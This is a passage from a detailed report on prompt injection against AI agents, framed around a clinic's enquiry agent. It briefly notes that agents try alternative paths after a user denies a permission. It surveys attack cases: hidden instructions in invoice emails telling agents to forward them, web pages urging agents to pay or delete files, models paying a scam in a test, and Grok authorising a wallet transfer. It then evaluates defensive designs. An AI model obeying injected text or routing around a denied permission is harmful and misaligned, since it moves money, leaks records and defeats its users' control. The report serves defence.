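An injury of this kind would be hard to recognise, though. Someone investigating a wrong dose would find a note recommending it and would probably blame a careless clinician or an ordinary model error. Models make such errors without any attacker; in the *JAMA Network Open* study, 10 of the 36 opioid conversations without an injection ended with a mildly inappropriate recommendation. To identify an attack, the investigator would have to think to look for the original message or document and a record of what the model had read, and be able to obtain both.

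The lack of documented injuries is reasonable evidence that prompt injection has not harmed patients on a large scale, since a cluster of strange prescriptions would probably have attracted attention. It is much weaker evidence that there have been no isolated cases, particularly delays in care, where the only sign might be a message answered too late.

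## Are attackers using this outside the laboratory?

Attackers put instructions for AI systems into real emails and web pages, and criminals advertise tools for producing them. There is much less evidence that the instructions work. The clearest confirmed loss is a cryptocurrency theft in May 2026. The security firms that found injected text in emails have not identified a victim.

The published evidence falls into four grades, from weakest to strongest: injected text found in a real message or web page, tools for sale among criminals, an agent observed following injected instructions, and a confirmed loss. A report belongs in the highest grade its findings support, which is sometimes lower than its headline implies.

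### Injected text in real email

*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a set of emails with fraudulent invoices for about $88,000 each, which Sublime Security, a company that sells email protection, observed on 22 October 2026. The emails went mostly to financial controllers, appeared to come from a founder or chief executive of the controller's company, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. These tactics are common in invoice fraud, but the emails also contained text, hidden from human readers, that instructed any agent reading the mailbox to forward the message and its PDF to an address at the same company, apparently to reach accounts payable.

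The attackers asked the agent to forward an invoice from the controller's mailbox, not to pay anyone or leak data. The forwarded invoice would look as if the controller had seen it, so a clerk who would question a stranger's invoice might pay this one. A rule against sending mail outside the company would not have stopped the agent from forwarding it.

Sublime tried the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some repeated it in a summary, and some recognised the injection and recommended reporting it. Trent does not report that any model forwarded the email or that any company paid, so this campaign is evidence only that attackers have sent emails containing injected text.

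Two weeks earlier, Barracuda, another email security firm, had described a phishing email that carried a malicious attachment for the recipient and hidden text for the recipient's AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). If the recipient overlooked the email, the hidden text was meant to make the assistant's summary present it as legitimate or urgent. In another of Barracuda's examples, hidden text in an invoice email was meant to add a false "priority action" to the summary, to change a supplier's payment details. Both are content manipulation, and both rely on an employee to take the harmful action. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Its *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had reported malicious prompts in harmless-looking emails more than a year before.

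The text in the October invoices was unusual because it was meant for an agent that could act. In June, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injection Sublime saw in real email was an attempt to make AI security tools rate a message as harmless. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an early example, a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025. If this kind of injection works on a security filter, a phishing email gets through, but the filter has no tools for forwarding invoices or looking up customers.

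On its product page *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, Sublime Security calls an attack on an agent "direct" injection and an attack on a filter "indirect" injection. These terms can confuse readers because both attacks are indirect under the usual definitions.

Emails can contain hidden text for reasons other than prompt injection. In September, Microsoft (2026) reported a large phishing campaign that used hidden characters associated with prompt injection for a different purpose. A researcher quoted in TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* found what looked like instructions to an AI in a phishing email, but said he could not be certain the attacker intended them as such. Counting every email with hidden text would therefore overstate the number of prompt injection attacks.

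### Injected text on the web

Web pages are easier to survey than private mailboxes. In April 2026, Google published a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Its researchers first searched for phrases common in known attacks, but most of the matches were articles about prompt injection. They then used Google's Gemini model to classify each match by its purpose and by whether it was out of place on the page, and people reviewed the results.

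Most of the genuine injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data, and several were meant to make an agent delete the files on its user's computer. Google judged the attempts unsophisticated and found no significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers published in 2025.

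The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate it would triple in a year. However, Google did not publish the number of pages, so the increase could be from a very small base. The archive also leaves out most social media, and a search for known phrases misses injections with unusual wording.

Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, reached a more alarming conclusion in March, writing that attackers were "actively" weaponising injection on the web. Using its own monitoring data, it described 12 cases, including four in which attackers tried to make an agent spend money. Across all its detections, the most common aim was to make the model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). It did not say how many detections there were.

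Unit 42 rated severity by what the attacker wanted, because defenders have little information about which attacks succeed. A command on a web page to delete a database therefore counts as "critical" even if no agent would carry it out. Google found similar commands and thought them unlikely to work. Unit 42 announces the first real-world "bypass" of an AI advertisement reviewer in one heading, but says in the text below that it knows of no confirmed success against a reviewer in use.

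The two surveys' findings differ less than their conclusions do. Unit 42 found 22 techniques and one page with 24 separate injection attempts, so some attackers are putting in real effort. But 85.2% of the methods it recorded for getting a model to comply were forms of persuasion, such as falsely claiming authority, which fits Google's judgement that most attempts are simple.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that Forcepoint, another security firm, found ten more examples on live websites, aimed at fraud, data destruction and theft of access keys. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* concluded from the Google and Forcepoint reports that such attacks are "slowly but surely" becoming more common on the web. Google gave no count, so nobody can say how common they are. None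 of these surveys covers email or enquiry forms, the routes into the clinic's agent.

### Tools for sale

In July 2026, the email security firm Proofpoint reported that sellers on closed criminal forums were advertising software that generates emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing injected instructions. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* gives a starting price of about $150 a month. Calendar invitations are useful to attackers because some calendars add them before the recipient accepts, so an agent that summarises the day's meetings may read an invitation that its user never opened.

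An advertisement shows that a seller expects customers, but sellers of criminal software have reason to exaggerate. Proofpoint called the methods experimental and thought it "debatable" whether an agent would process one of the sample PDFs as intended. Even a tool that rarely works can be worth buying at this price, because one paid invoice of $88,000 would cover the subscription for almost 49 years.

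Proofpoint also wrote that criminals had attacked AI systems less than many security leaders expected, probably because deceiving people still works so well. This is credible partly because Proofpoint sells protection and would gain from reporting a greater threat. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), updated in November, still reported no evidence from Proofpoint that criminals were using the methods widely.

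### Models that paid, in a test

Zscaler, a cloud security firm, gave real attackers' pages to an agent. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website posing as software documentation, with hidden text that presented a $3 payment as a routine step in fixing an error. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models in a sealed test environment. Four models made the payment: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two of Meta's Llama models. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had the highest failure rate in the Gray Swan competition.

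The second campaign used a fake version of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text presenting it as the real one. Two of the 26 models accepted the fake as real under some conditions, but none did when Zscaler also supplied the genuine site. An agent is harder to fool when it has a reliable record to check against, as it would when handling an invoice from a supplier already on file.

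No real money moved in Zscaler's tests, although the company said they demonstrated "measurable real-world impact". The scammers had received payments in their cryptocurrency wallet, but these were larger than the amounts their page requested, and Zscaler suspected they came from earlier scams. Zscaler's report does not show that the campaigns caused financial losses, although OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, states that they did.

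Counting reports can also mean counting the same attacker twice. One website selling running shoes is on both Unit 42's and Zscaler's lists of malicious addresses.

### A confirmed theft

In May 2026, an attacker took cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. Bankr, a trading service, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok's account had one, although nobody at xAI administered it, according to Bankr's founder in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. The attacker sent the wallet a digital collectible that unlocked its transfer tools, then posted a message that led Grok to authorise a transfer.

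The stolen tokens were worth between $150,000 and $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). Bankr's founder said that about 80% had been returned, which would leave $30,000 to $40,000 unreturned. The AI Incident Database also lists the theft.

CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* points out that nobody stole a password or a private key. No limit had stopped the transfer, so the recovery depended on negotiation. This is another confused deputy problem, because Bankr accepted an order from the account that controlled the wallet, but a stranger was behind it. Anyone can write to Grok, just as anyone can fill in the clinic's form.

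An agent can lose money without being attacked. Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* contrasts the theft with an earlier case in which a bot sent a stranger $250,000 in tokens because of a coding error.

The table shows where each report belongs.

| Evidence | Reports | Main question left open |
|---|---|---|
| Injected text found | Trent on Sublime's invoices, Mascellino and Barracuda, Scholten and Filar, SC Media, TechNadu (intent uncertain), Google, Unit 42, Infosecurity Magazine on Forcepoint | Did any agent obey? |
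| Tools for sale | Proofpoint | Do buyers use them, and do they work? |
| Agent observed obeying | Zscaler | Did anyone's own agent pay? |
| Confirmed loss | BeInCrypto, CryptoSlate and others on Grok's wallet | Has this happened through a business inbox? |

### Why successes may go unrecorded

The Grok theft was unusually easy to reconstruct because the posts on X and the transfer were both public. An attack on a company's inbox would leave traces in private systems, where staff might not recognise them.

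An agent acts with valid credentials, so its actions look authorised. ThaiCERT's *AI-Linked Email Accounts Could Become a New Insider Threat in Organizations* describes a 2026 Barracuda test in which security systems missed the misuse of an AI-enabled mailbox because every email came from a legitimate, authenticated account. That test began with a stolen account, but an injected instruction would produce the same kind of email without the theft. KnowBe4's *Prompt Injection and the Rise of Agentic Risk* describes an attack in which the victim noticed nothing, the AI reported nothing unusual and there was no outside login to investigate.

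Logs often record what an agent did but not what it read, so an investigator may not be able to tell an attack from a model error. Underhill advises organisations to log the sources of content along with the tool calls.

Investigators could also mistake a successful attack for something else. If a company paid one of the $88,000 invoices, investigators would probably call it invoice fraud and might never ask whether an agent had forwarded the email. They might make a similar mistake about a wrong dose in a clinic.

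Some victims would know they had been attacked and not say so. Privacy law requires a clinic to report many disclosures of patients' records, but a private company that pays a false invoice may have no duty to tell the public. Even a public breach notice may not explain how the attacker got in.

### Why finding the text does not show that it works

For the October emails to work as intended, the recipient needed an agent that read the mailbox and could forward mail without approval, the agent had to follow the injected instructions, and someone in accounts had to pay. Suppose attackers sent 10,000 such emails, one recipient in 20 had such an agent, and the agents followed the instructions 0.2% of the time, the rate for a single attempt against Claude Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. The agents would forward one email. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.1%, they would forward 15 or 16. All the numbers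 except the benchmark rates are invented, but they show how a security firm could find thousands of injected emails while almost none succeeded.

Adding the text takes attackers very little effort, since they are sending the email to a human anyway, so its presence doesn't show that they expect it to work. A researcher who had seen a few dozen unique cases of hidden text aimed at email filters in one week told IT Brew, "We did not see it work". Sublime Security's answer to whether one such method works was "It depends." A firm that blocks an email before delivery never learns what the recipient's agent would have done with it.

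Most of these firms, including Sublime, Barracuda, Proofpoint, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and Forcepoint, sell products that detect or block such attacks. Their reports are useful because they draw on customer traffic that outsiders can't easily obtain. But the firms choose which examples to publish, and several omit the totals that would show how common the attacks are. They are more reliable when they report finding injected text than when they describe its impact, which they often infer from what the attacker intended.

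## How can a system read a message without letting it choose the action?

An organisation can limit what a successful attack can do without knowing how often real attacks succeed. It can assume that some message will eventually take control of the model that reads it, and build the system so that this model cannot take dangerous actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) says that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be "impossible" for that input to trigger a consequential action, such as a tool call that discloses data, changes a record, moves money or affects care. This principle has to cover the values in the call as well as the choice of tool, because the right tool can do harm when it acts on the wrong patient.

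Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model. They ask instead what a more limited agent could do safely, and all their proposed designs restrict the agent in some way.

### Which combinations are dangerous?

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, had already set out the three conditions that Paz listed after PipeLeak: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent that meets all three is vulnerable to data theft. Willison particularly warns people who connect tools themselves, because a vendor can fix a leak in its own product but not in a combination of tools a customer has assembled. He has little faith in filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% "very much a failing grade" in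 web security.

The trifecta covers only data theft, so it misses harmful changes such as Tenable's zero-price trip. Removing the clinic agent's email tool would break the trifecta, but a message could still make the agent delete an allergy from a patient's chart.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case by widening the list. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

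- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, either by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable check. Meta's example is an email assistant, which a developer could make safer by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, keeping it away from real data, or having a person check each draft to an unfamiliar address.

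In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the addition of "changing state" but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do damage even if it sees nothing private. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property includes any system that matters, so an agent without it could write only to something like an isolated test environment. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". The rule is sound under Ayzenberg's reading, but an administrator who takes "sensitive" to mean "confidential" could still approve an agent that edits the appointment diary.

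Meta acknowledges that the rule also has limits. It is meant to prevent the most serious consequences, and Meta counts misinformation in an agent's response as less serious. In a clinic, though, a wrong answer about a drug might be the worst outcome.

The clinic's original agent has all three properties, so under the rule it could not handle enquiries on its own. But the rule applies to a session, meaning one run with a fresh context, so one session could read the message and another could act. This helps only if the attacker's words don't pass from the first session to the second.

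### A reader and a planner

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a way to keep them apart. A privileged planner takes instructions from the user and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined reader processes untrusted text but has no tools. Between them is a controller, which is ordinary software. If a receptionist asks for a summary of the newest enquiry, the system works as follows:

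1. The controller passes the receptionist's request to the planner.
2. The planner asks the controller to fetch the enquiry and store it under a name, such as VAR1.
3. The controller fetches the enquiry and tells the planner only that VAR1 now exists.
4. The planner asks for a summary of VAR1.
5. The controller gives the real text to the reader and stores the reader's summary as VAR2.
6. The planner writes a reply containing the name VAR2, and the controller replaces the name with the summary when it displays the reply.

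An instruction hidden in the enquiry can take over the reader at step 5, but the reader can only write text. The planner, which can look up patients, receives only two names.

Willison allowed one exception, which lets the planner see the reader's output if software can verify that it is one of a fixed set of categories. Any other output could pass the attack on, because a message that controls the reader can make it write new instructions for the next model.

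He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes software harder to build and less pleasant to use. One programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner undoes the protection. A hijacked reader could also write a summary that persuades the user to copy private data somewhere.

Hiding an email's text from the planner does not prevent data-flow manipulation, in which an injection changes the data that the plan uses. Suppose the receptionist asks the system to send a patient's referral letter to the specialist named in an email. The planner has the reader extract the address, stores it as VAR3, and sends the letter to VAR3. If the email contains an injection, the reader can return the attacker's address instead. The planner then follows its plan exactly but sends the letter to the wrong person.

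### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues place Willison's design among six patterns, which differ in how much they fix before the agent reads anything untrusted.

| Pattern | What the design restricts | What a malicious text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a list of predefined actions and never reads the results | Influence the pick, if the text is part of the request |
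| Plan, then execute | The agent commits to a sequence of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the values and wording inside those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted result | Falsify the result for its own document |
| Dual model | The planner handles untrusted text only by name | Falsify the values that the planner passes on unseen |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a whole program before any model reads outside text | Change the content that the program handles |
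| Context minimisation | Software deletes the request before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion |

In their example of planning ahead, a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the user's boss. The assistant commits to reading the calendar and then sending one email to one address. An injection in a calendar entry can't add another recipient or tool call, but it can completely rewrite the email.

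Planning ahead requires a trusted person to say what the plan is for. At the clinic, an incoming message starts the agent, and the only trusted request is to deal with the new enquiry. The planner can't choose between moving an appointment and queueing a prescription without information from the message. Patterns that work well for a personal assistant therefore need a narrow, controlled way for the message to affect what happens next before they can work for an inbox.

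### Tracking where data came from

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that follows the "code, then execute" pattern and addresses the problem of the misdirected referral letter. Willison explains that CaMeL converts the user's request into steps in a Python-like language, then checks each step's inputs and outputs to make sure data goes only where it should. In the referral example, the system would record that the address came from an outsider's email, and a policy could stop it from sending a patient's letter there.

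This kind of checking is called information-flow control. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a version at Microsoft called FIDES and set out its rules precisely. Each piece of data has a label, either trusted or untrusted. The label of any result follows from the labels of everything that went into it:

label(result) = label(input 1) ⊔ label(input 2) ⊔ …

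The symbol ⊔ combines two labels and gives "untrusted" if either is untrusted, so a result is trusted only if everything it depends on is trusted. A reply based on the clinic's diary and a stranger's enquiry is untrusted, even if most of it came from the diary. FIDES treats a model's output as depending on the model's whole context, because software can't yet trace precisely which words influenced an answer.

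A second label records who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both.

Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against two policies. A consequential call may go ahead only if the choice of tool and all its values are trusted. Data may go out only if every recipient is entitled to read it. The second policy doesn't stop an injection from steering the agent, but it limits what the attacker can get. An organisation can also adjust the policies to the tool, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but letting the body include text from the web.

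These rules would make an ordinary agent nearly useless after it read its first email, because one untrusted message in the context makes every later decision untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in named variables, as Willison's design does. It hides only data that would lower the context's label, so the planner can still see the rest.

Sometimes the planner needs information from the hidden text. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one requests a meeting. In FIDES, a quarantined reader checks for a meeting request, and software restricts its output to yes or no. The planner receives only that answer. If it is yes, the reader extracts the details into a separate variable, which goes to the calendar tool without passing through the planner.

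Strictly speaking, this breaks the first policy, because an untrusted answer influenced the decision to create an event. Costa and colleagues justify an exception by how much information an answer can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, too little to hold an instruction. A choice from a fixed list carries a few bits, and free text can carry any amount.

### The clinic, redesigned

The clinic can build on that exception by sending each new enquiry to a quarantined reader that has no tools, no patient records and no memory of earlier messages. The reader returns three things: an enquiry type from a list of six, a preferred date within the next 90 days or a blank, and "morning", "afternoon" or "either". Software rejects any other output and sends the enquiry to a receptionist. The booking reference has its own box on the web form, so no model needs to handle it.

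No second model plans the response. With only six types, the clinic's developers can write the next step for each one in advance.

| Enquiry type | What the fixed code does |
|---|---|
| New appointment | Sends the standard booking link |
| Change to an appointment | Looks up the booking and sends a confirmation request to the phone number on file |
| Repeat prescription | Adds the original message to the prescriber's queue |
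| Symptoms or medical question | Adds the original message to the nurse's queue |
| Bill or paperwork | Adds the original message to the office queue |
| Anything else | Adds the original message to the receptionist's queue |

The earlier message asks about an appointment and tells the agent to put another patient's details in the reply. Even if that message completely controls the reader, the reader has no record to disclose and no way to request one. It can return any of the six types, with any permitted date, but none of them leads to code that sends a patient's details to the sender. If the sender typed another patient's booking reference, the confirmation request goes to that patient's phone.

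The message still helps to pick one of six routes, so the design satisfies the principle only because no route completes a consequential action based on the message alone. If the developers changed the code so that "change to an appointment" moved the booking immediately, any sender with a valid reference could move it, even with the reader isolated. Deciding what each route should be allowed to do, and who should approve it, is a separate matter of permissions.

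The standard defence against SQL injection works here too, because the booking reference can go into a parameterised query. Everything the reader returns needs the same care, because in HiddenLayer's account of the AI scribe, the damage came from ordinary software that accepted a model's text without checking it.

### Why six choices are safer than a sentence

The number of bits a channel can carry is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outputs it allows. For six enquiry types, this is:

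log2(6) ≈ 2.6 bits

The date has 91 possible values, including the blank, and adds about 6.5 bits, while the time of day has three and adds 1.6. Altogether the reader can return 6 × 91 × 3 = 1,638 outputs, or about 10.7 bits. No instruction to another model fits in that space. The developers can run the code on all 1,638 outputs and check what it does with each, which nobody could do for every possible email.

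Suppose the reader model also writes a short summary so that a second model can write a friendlier reply. Even with only lower-case letters and spaces, a 200-character summary can carry up to about 950 bits, which is ample room for a hijacked reader to include an instruction. If the second model has tools, the stranger's text can again influence how it uses them, even though the reader model has rewritten that text.

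A summary field that accepts any string is still free text. A surname is safer if the software checks it against the clinic's records and passes on only the matching record number.

If staff want a summary, the controller can attach it to the task in their queue without showing it to any model that can act. The summary could still mislead the person who reads it, as could a wrong enquiry type or a false date that passes every check. The bit count limits an attacker's ability to pass on instructions, but it doesn't measure harm, because one wrong choice from a list of six can leave an urgent message in the billing queue.

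The model that reads messages must also have no access to private data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an email assistant whose quarantined model drafts replies. If that model has sensitive information in its context, an injection can make it hide the information in a draft, which the planner then sends without seeing. A clinic would create the same problem if it gave its reading model the patient's chart for context.

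Two of their other examples resemble the clinic. For an assistant that books hotels and restaurants, they recommend fixing the plan when the user makes the request and having a separate model judge each piece of outside text. For a chatbot that passes patients' symptoms to a doctor, they suggest that the model record the symptoms in a structured form with no free-text answers. They think this leaves no room for an injection and keeps most of the chatbot's usefulness, provided that symptoms fit a rigid format. Many symptoms don't, so the redesigned clinic gives the nurse the original message.

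### How the designs did on AgentDojo

Most of the published figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It has 97 user tasks, such as making a reservation or paying a bill, in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the chat service Slack. To test attacks, researchers place an injection in the data that the agent reads during a task. They report how often the agent completes the user's task and how often it achieves the attacker's goal. Both figures are necessary because an agent could resist every attack by doing nothing. Wen and colleagues found that IsolateGPT, one of the systems they tested, stopped every attack but completed only 6.25% of tasks when there was no attack.

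They also ran CaMeL and their own system, AgentSys, published in 2026. In AgentSys, the main agent specifies which fields it needs before each tool call. A separate worker reads the raw result and returns only those fields to the main agent. The worker can make further tool calls. If one of these could have side effects, another model first checks it against the user's request, without access to the untrusted text.

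| System | Model | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks, no defence | Harmless tasks, with the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, run by Wen and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 63.5% | 30.0% |
| AgentSys | GPT-4o-mini | 0.78% | 63.5% | 64.4% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 0% | 84% | 50% |

The FIDES figures are simple averages of its results in the four settings. Costa and colleagues used a different model and their own version of the tests, so FIDES can't be ranked against the other two from this table.

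The result for CaMeL may be unfairly low, because Wen and colleagues were testing a competitor and used a small model. CaMeL relies on the model to write a correct program before it sees any of the data, and a stronger model would probably do this better. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. CaMeL also used the most tokens of the systems whose token use Wen and colleagues report, about seven times as many as an undefended agent. AgentSys used about four times as many as an undefended agent.

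AgentSys seems to avoid the trade-off, since it completed slightly more tasks than the undefended agent. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the main agent's shorter context, which helps the model keep to the user's request. But AgentSys can let through an attacker's words, which the stricter systems block. Its main agent accepts any output that software can parse as a structured object, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the object's text fields can still contain those words. When they attacked this channel with an automated method that refined its attempts, the attack success rate rose to 2.06% overall and 6.94% in the banking tasks.

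In tests of FIDES, policy checks stopped every injection, both against FIDES and against an ordinary agent. Without the checks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, which hides text in variables. The main benefit of hiding text was that the agent could complete more tasks under the policy, with FIDES completing 50% on average and the ordinary agent 42%.

An agent can also reach zero successful attacks in these tests without a policy of this kind. AgentSentry, Zhang and colleagues' system for rerunning an agent's decisions, did so in their main tests, and the agent completed an average of 76.1% of user tasks under attack. This result is good, but it applies only to the attacks they tried. MELON, an earlier system that also reruns the agent, stopped all the fixed attacks in one set of tests but failed against 89% of automated adaptive ones, according to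 a chart from Nasr and colleagues that Willison reproduces.

### What exactly is guaranteed?

The guarantee in FIDES doesn't depend on the wording of an attack, because the software that checks the labels never interprets the message. An attacker therefore can't improve the odds by sending many variations. This is an advantage over a trained model or a detector, but FIDES doesn't guarantee complete safety from prompt injection.

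This protection covers direct flows of data. Untrusted text can't choose a consequential tool or fill in a value where the policy requires trusted data, and confidential data can't go to someone outside its list of readers. The protection doesn't cover what an observer could infer from the agent's behaviour. If the agent sends a reminder only to patients with a certain diagnosis, anyone who knows that rule and sees who gets a reminder can infer the diagnosis, even though no record left the system. Costa and colleagues chose this limit because blocking such inferences would prevent the agent from taking most useful actions once it had read anything confidential.

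The guarantee also assumes that the user, the system prompt and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and that the labels are right. In the AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A clinic can't label fields this way because it doesn't know which ones future attacks will use. If it labels referral letters as trusted because they come from other doctors, an altered letter will pass every check.

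The guarantee also does not cover whether text is true. An email can make the reader produce an empty summary, and FIDES will deliver it to the right person. Costa and colleagues reviewed the attacks that AgentDojo had recorded as successful and excluded some from their count, including those that changed only the wording of a text. Their count of zero therefore means that no attack produced a forbidden action or leak.

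A policy can permit an action that is a poor choice. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged the payment by its amount alone, without reading the untrusted description, and changed the password. The policy allowed this because the agent had relied only on trusted data.

The other designs guarantee less. A plan fixed in advance protects the sequence of tool calls, and Willison's original design keeps the planner from reading hostile text, but in both an injection can still corrupt the values. AgentSys reduces the number of successful attacks without ruling them out. In the redesigned clinic, whatever a message contains, the system will do one of the things that the developers wrote for those 1,638 outputs, as long as the reader has no other way to affect the system. None of the published tests covers this guarantee,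 and Costa and colleagues left forced output formats out of their AgentDojo runs because most of the tasks didn't need them.

### What the clinic gives up

A patient might write that she is away until the 12th, her daughter can collect the tablets, and she would like the blood test moved to after she starts them, unless the doctor wants it sooner. An open-ended agent could check the chart and work out three or four connected steps. The redesigned system can only choose "anything else" and leave the message to the receptionist.

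Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-dependent, because the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. They make up 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but about 43% of its Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks. Most of FIDES's failures on the banking tasks were by design, because many of those tasks require the agent to read a file and do what it says, and the policy can't distinguish a bill with payment instructions from an attack.

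One argument for accepting the loss is that nobody yet has a reliable way to make a model follow only the legitimate instructions in untrusted text. The loss is also predictable, whereas a record can leak without warning and can't be recalled. If 30% of the 10,000 monthly messages in the earlier example don't fit the five specific types, staff handle those 3,000, as they did before the clinic had an agent.

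The argument against this protection is that it hampers ordinary work every day, while attacks are rare and the best models now resist most of them. Many organisations would see little reason to have an agent that completes 50% of its tasks. Slow answers also harm patients, and a clinic that sends thousands of messages back to an overworked receptionist may cause more delay than any attacker would. Willison's worry about complexity also applies, because a small organisation could easily build one of these systems badly and trust it too much.

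The case for separation is stronger for the clinic. Most of its enquiries are of a few familiar kinds, its records are sensitive, and a person needs to look at unusual messages anyway. A shop whose agent can only answer questions about opening hours and stock has much less to protect and could reasonably let a well-trained model read and reply in one step. Organisations can also combine the two approaches, with fixed routes for anything that involves a record and an open-ended model that writes drafts but cannot send them.

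Better models will complete some of the tasks that FIDES failed. Its policy allowed these tasks, but GPT-4o confused the variable names or made an unnecessary call, which a stronger model does less often. Tasks that the policy forbids will stay forbidden however capable the model becomes. A clinic's inbox involves more of these than a personal assistant's work does, because almost everything the clinic does for a patient starts with what the patient wrote.

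## What should the agent be permitted to do, and who should approve it?

The clinic's fixed routes keep a message from triggering a consequential action, but developers still have to decide what the code on each route may do. This matters even more for an organisation that keeps an open-ended agent, since a hijacked agent can misuse every permission it has. Security engineers start from least privilege, which means giving a component only the access its present task needs. The clinic's original agent had far more access than most enquiries require. Its login could open any chart, change the diary and email any address, although most enquiries concern one patient and one appointment.

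### Limits that ordinary software can enforce

In the original design, the model wrote the patient's name into the lookup call, so a message could make it write a different name. When a patient writes through the portal, the software can instead identify the patient from the account and start a session that reaches only that patient's record. The lookup tool then has no field for a patient's name, and injected text can't select anyone else's chart.

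A public web form has no login, and a name and date of birth are weak proof of identity because relatives and former partners often know them. The redesigned clinic therefore asks for confirmation through the phone number on file. Even if a message leads the model to misidentify its sender as the patient, the software still requires a reply from that number.

An agent should start with no write access. One that answers questions about appointments only needs to read the diary. If an agent must make changes, the clinic can limit those changes to specific fields, which would have protected the price in Tenable's travel agent. The software can also stage a change by storing the new value beside the old one until someone accepts it. In a chart, a pending allergy must not look like a confirmed one, or a doctor may act on it before anyone has reviewed it.

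The software can send outgoing messages to the contact details in the patient's record and ignore any given in the enquiry. This makes the details on file a target, because someone who can change the phone number there will receive every later confirmation. Changing contact details therefore needs more protection than moving an appointment.

Blocking outbound connections stops data from leaving through a link or a web request, but the block has to cover every tool that can send data out. PipeLeak used email after Salesforce had restricted web addresses. An agent may also get around a block without an attacker's help. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents try alternative paths after a user denies a request.

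| Limit | Harm it stops | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| One patient per session | Disclosure of other patients' records | Misuse of that patient's own record |
| Identity check outside the model | A stranger acting as the patient | Misuse by someone who has the patient's phone |
| Read-only access by default | Altered charts, bookings and prices | Changes to any field the clinic has opened |
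| Recipients taken from the record | Records sent to a stranger | False or unsuitable content sent to the right person |
| Blocked outbound connections | Data leaving through links and web requests | Data leaving through a permitted service |
| Spending and rate limits | Large thefts and bulk copying | Small losses |
| Staged writes that keep the old value | Lasting damage to a record | Harm if someone acts on the change first |
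| Log of what the model read | None directly, but staff can find and trace an attack | Any harm that happens before staff check the log |

These limits make it harder to copy records in bulk. Copying 50,000 customers' details through Zenity's replica would have taken about 500 emails, but would take 50,000 if each session could reach only one record. The clinic group in the earlier example receives about 330 messages a day, so it could cap lookups at 500 a day, and copying 50,000 records would then take at least 100 days. The cap would not stop a man who needs only one lookup to find his former wife's new address. To stop him, the clinic needs the identity check and the fixed recipient.

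The limits also slow down legitimate requests. A parent who writes about two children needs two sessions or a receptionist, and a patient with a new phone has to prove who she is before she can do anything else.

### Nine agents at a healthcare company

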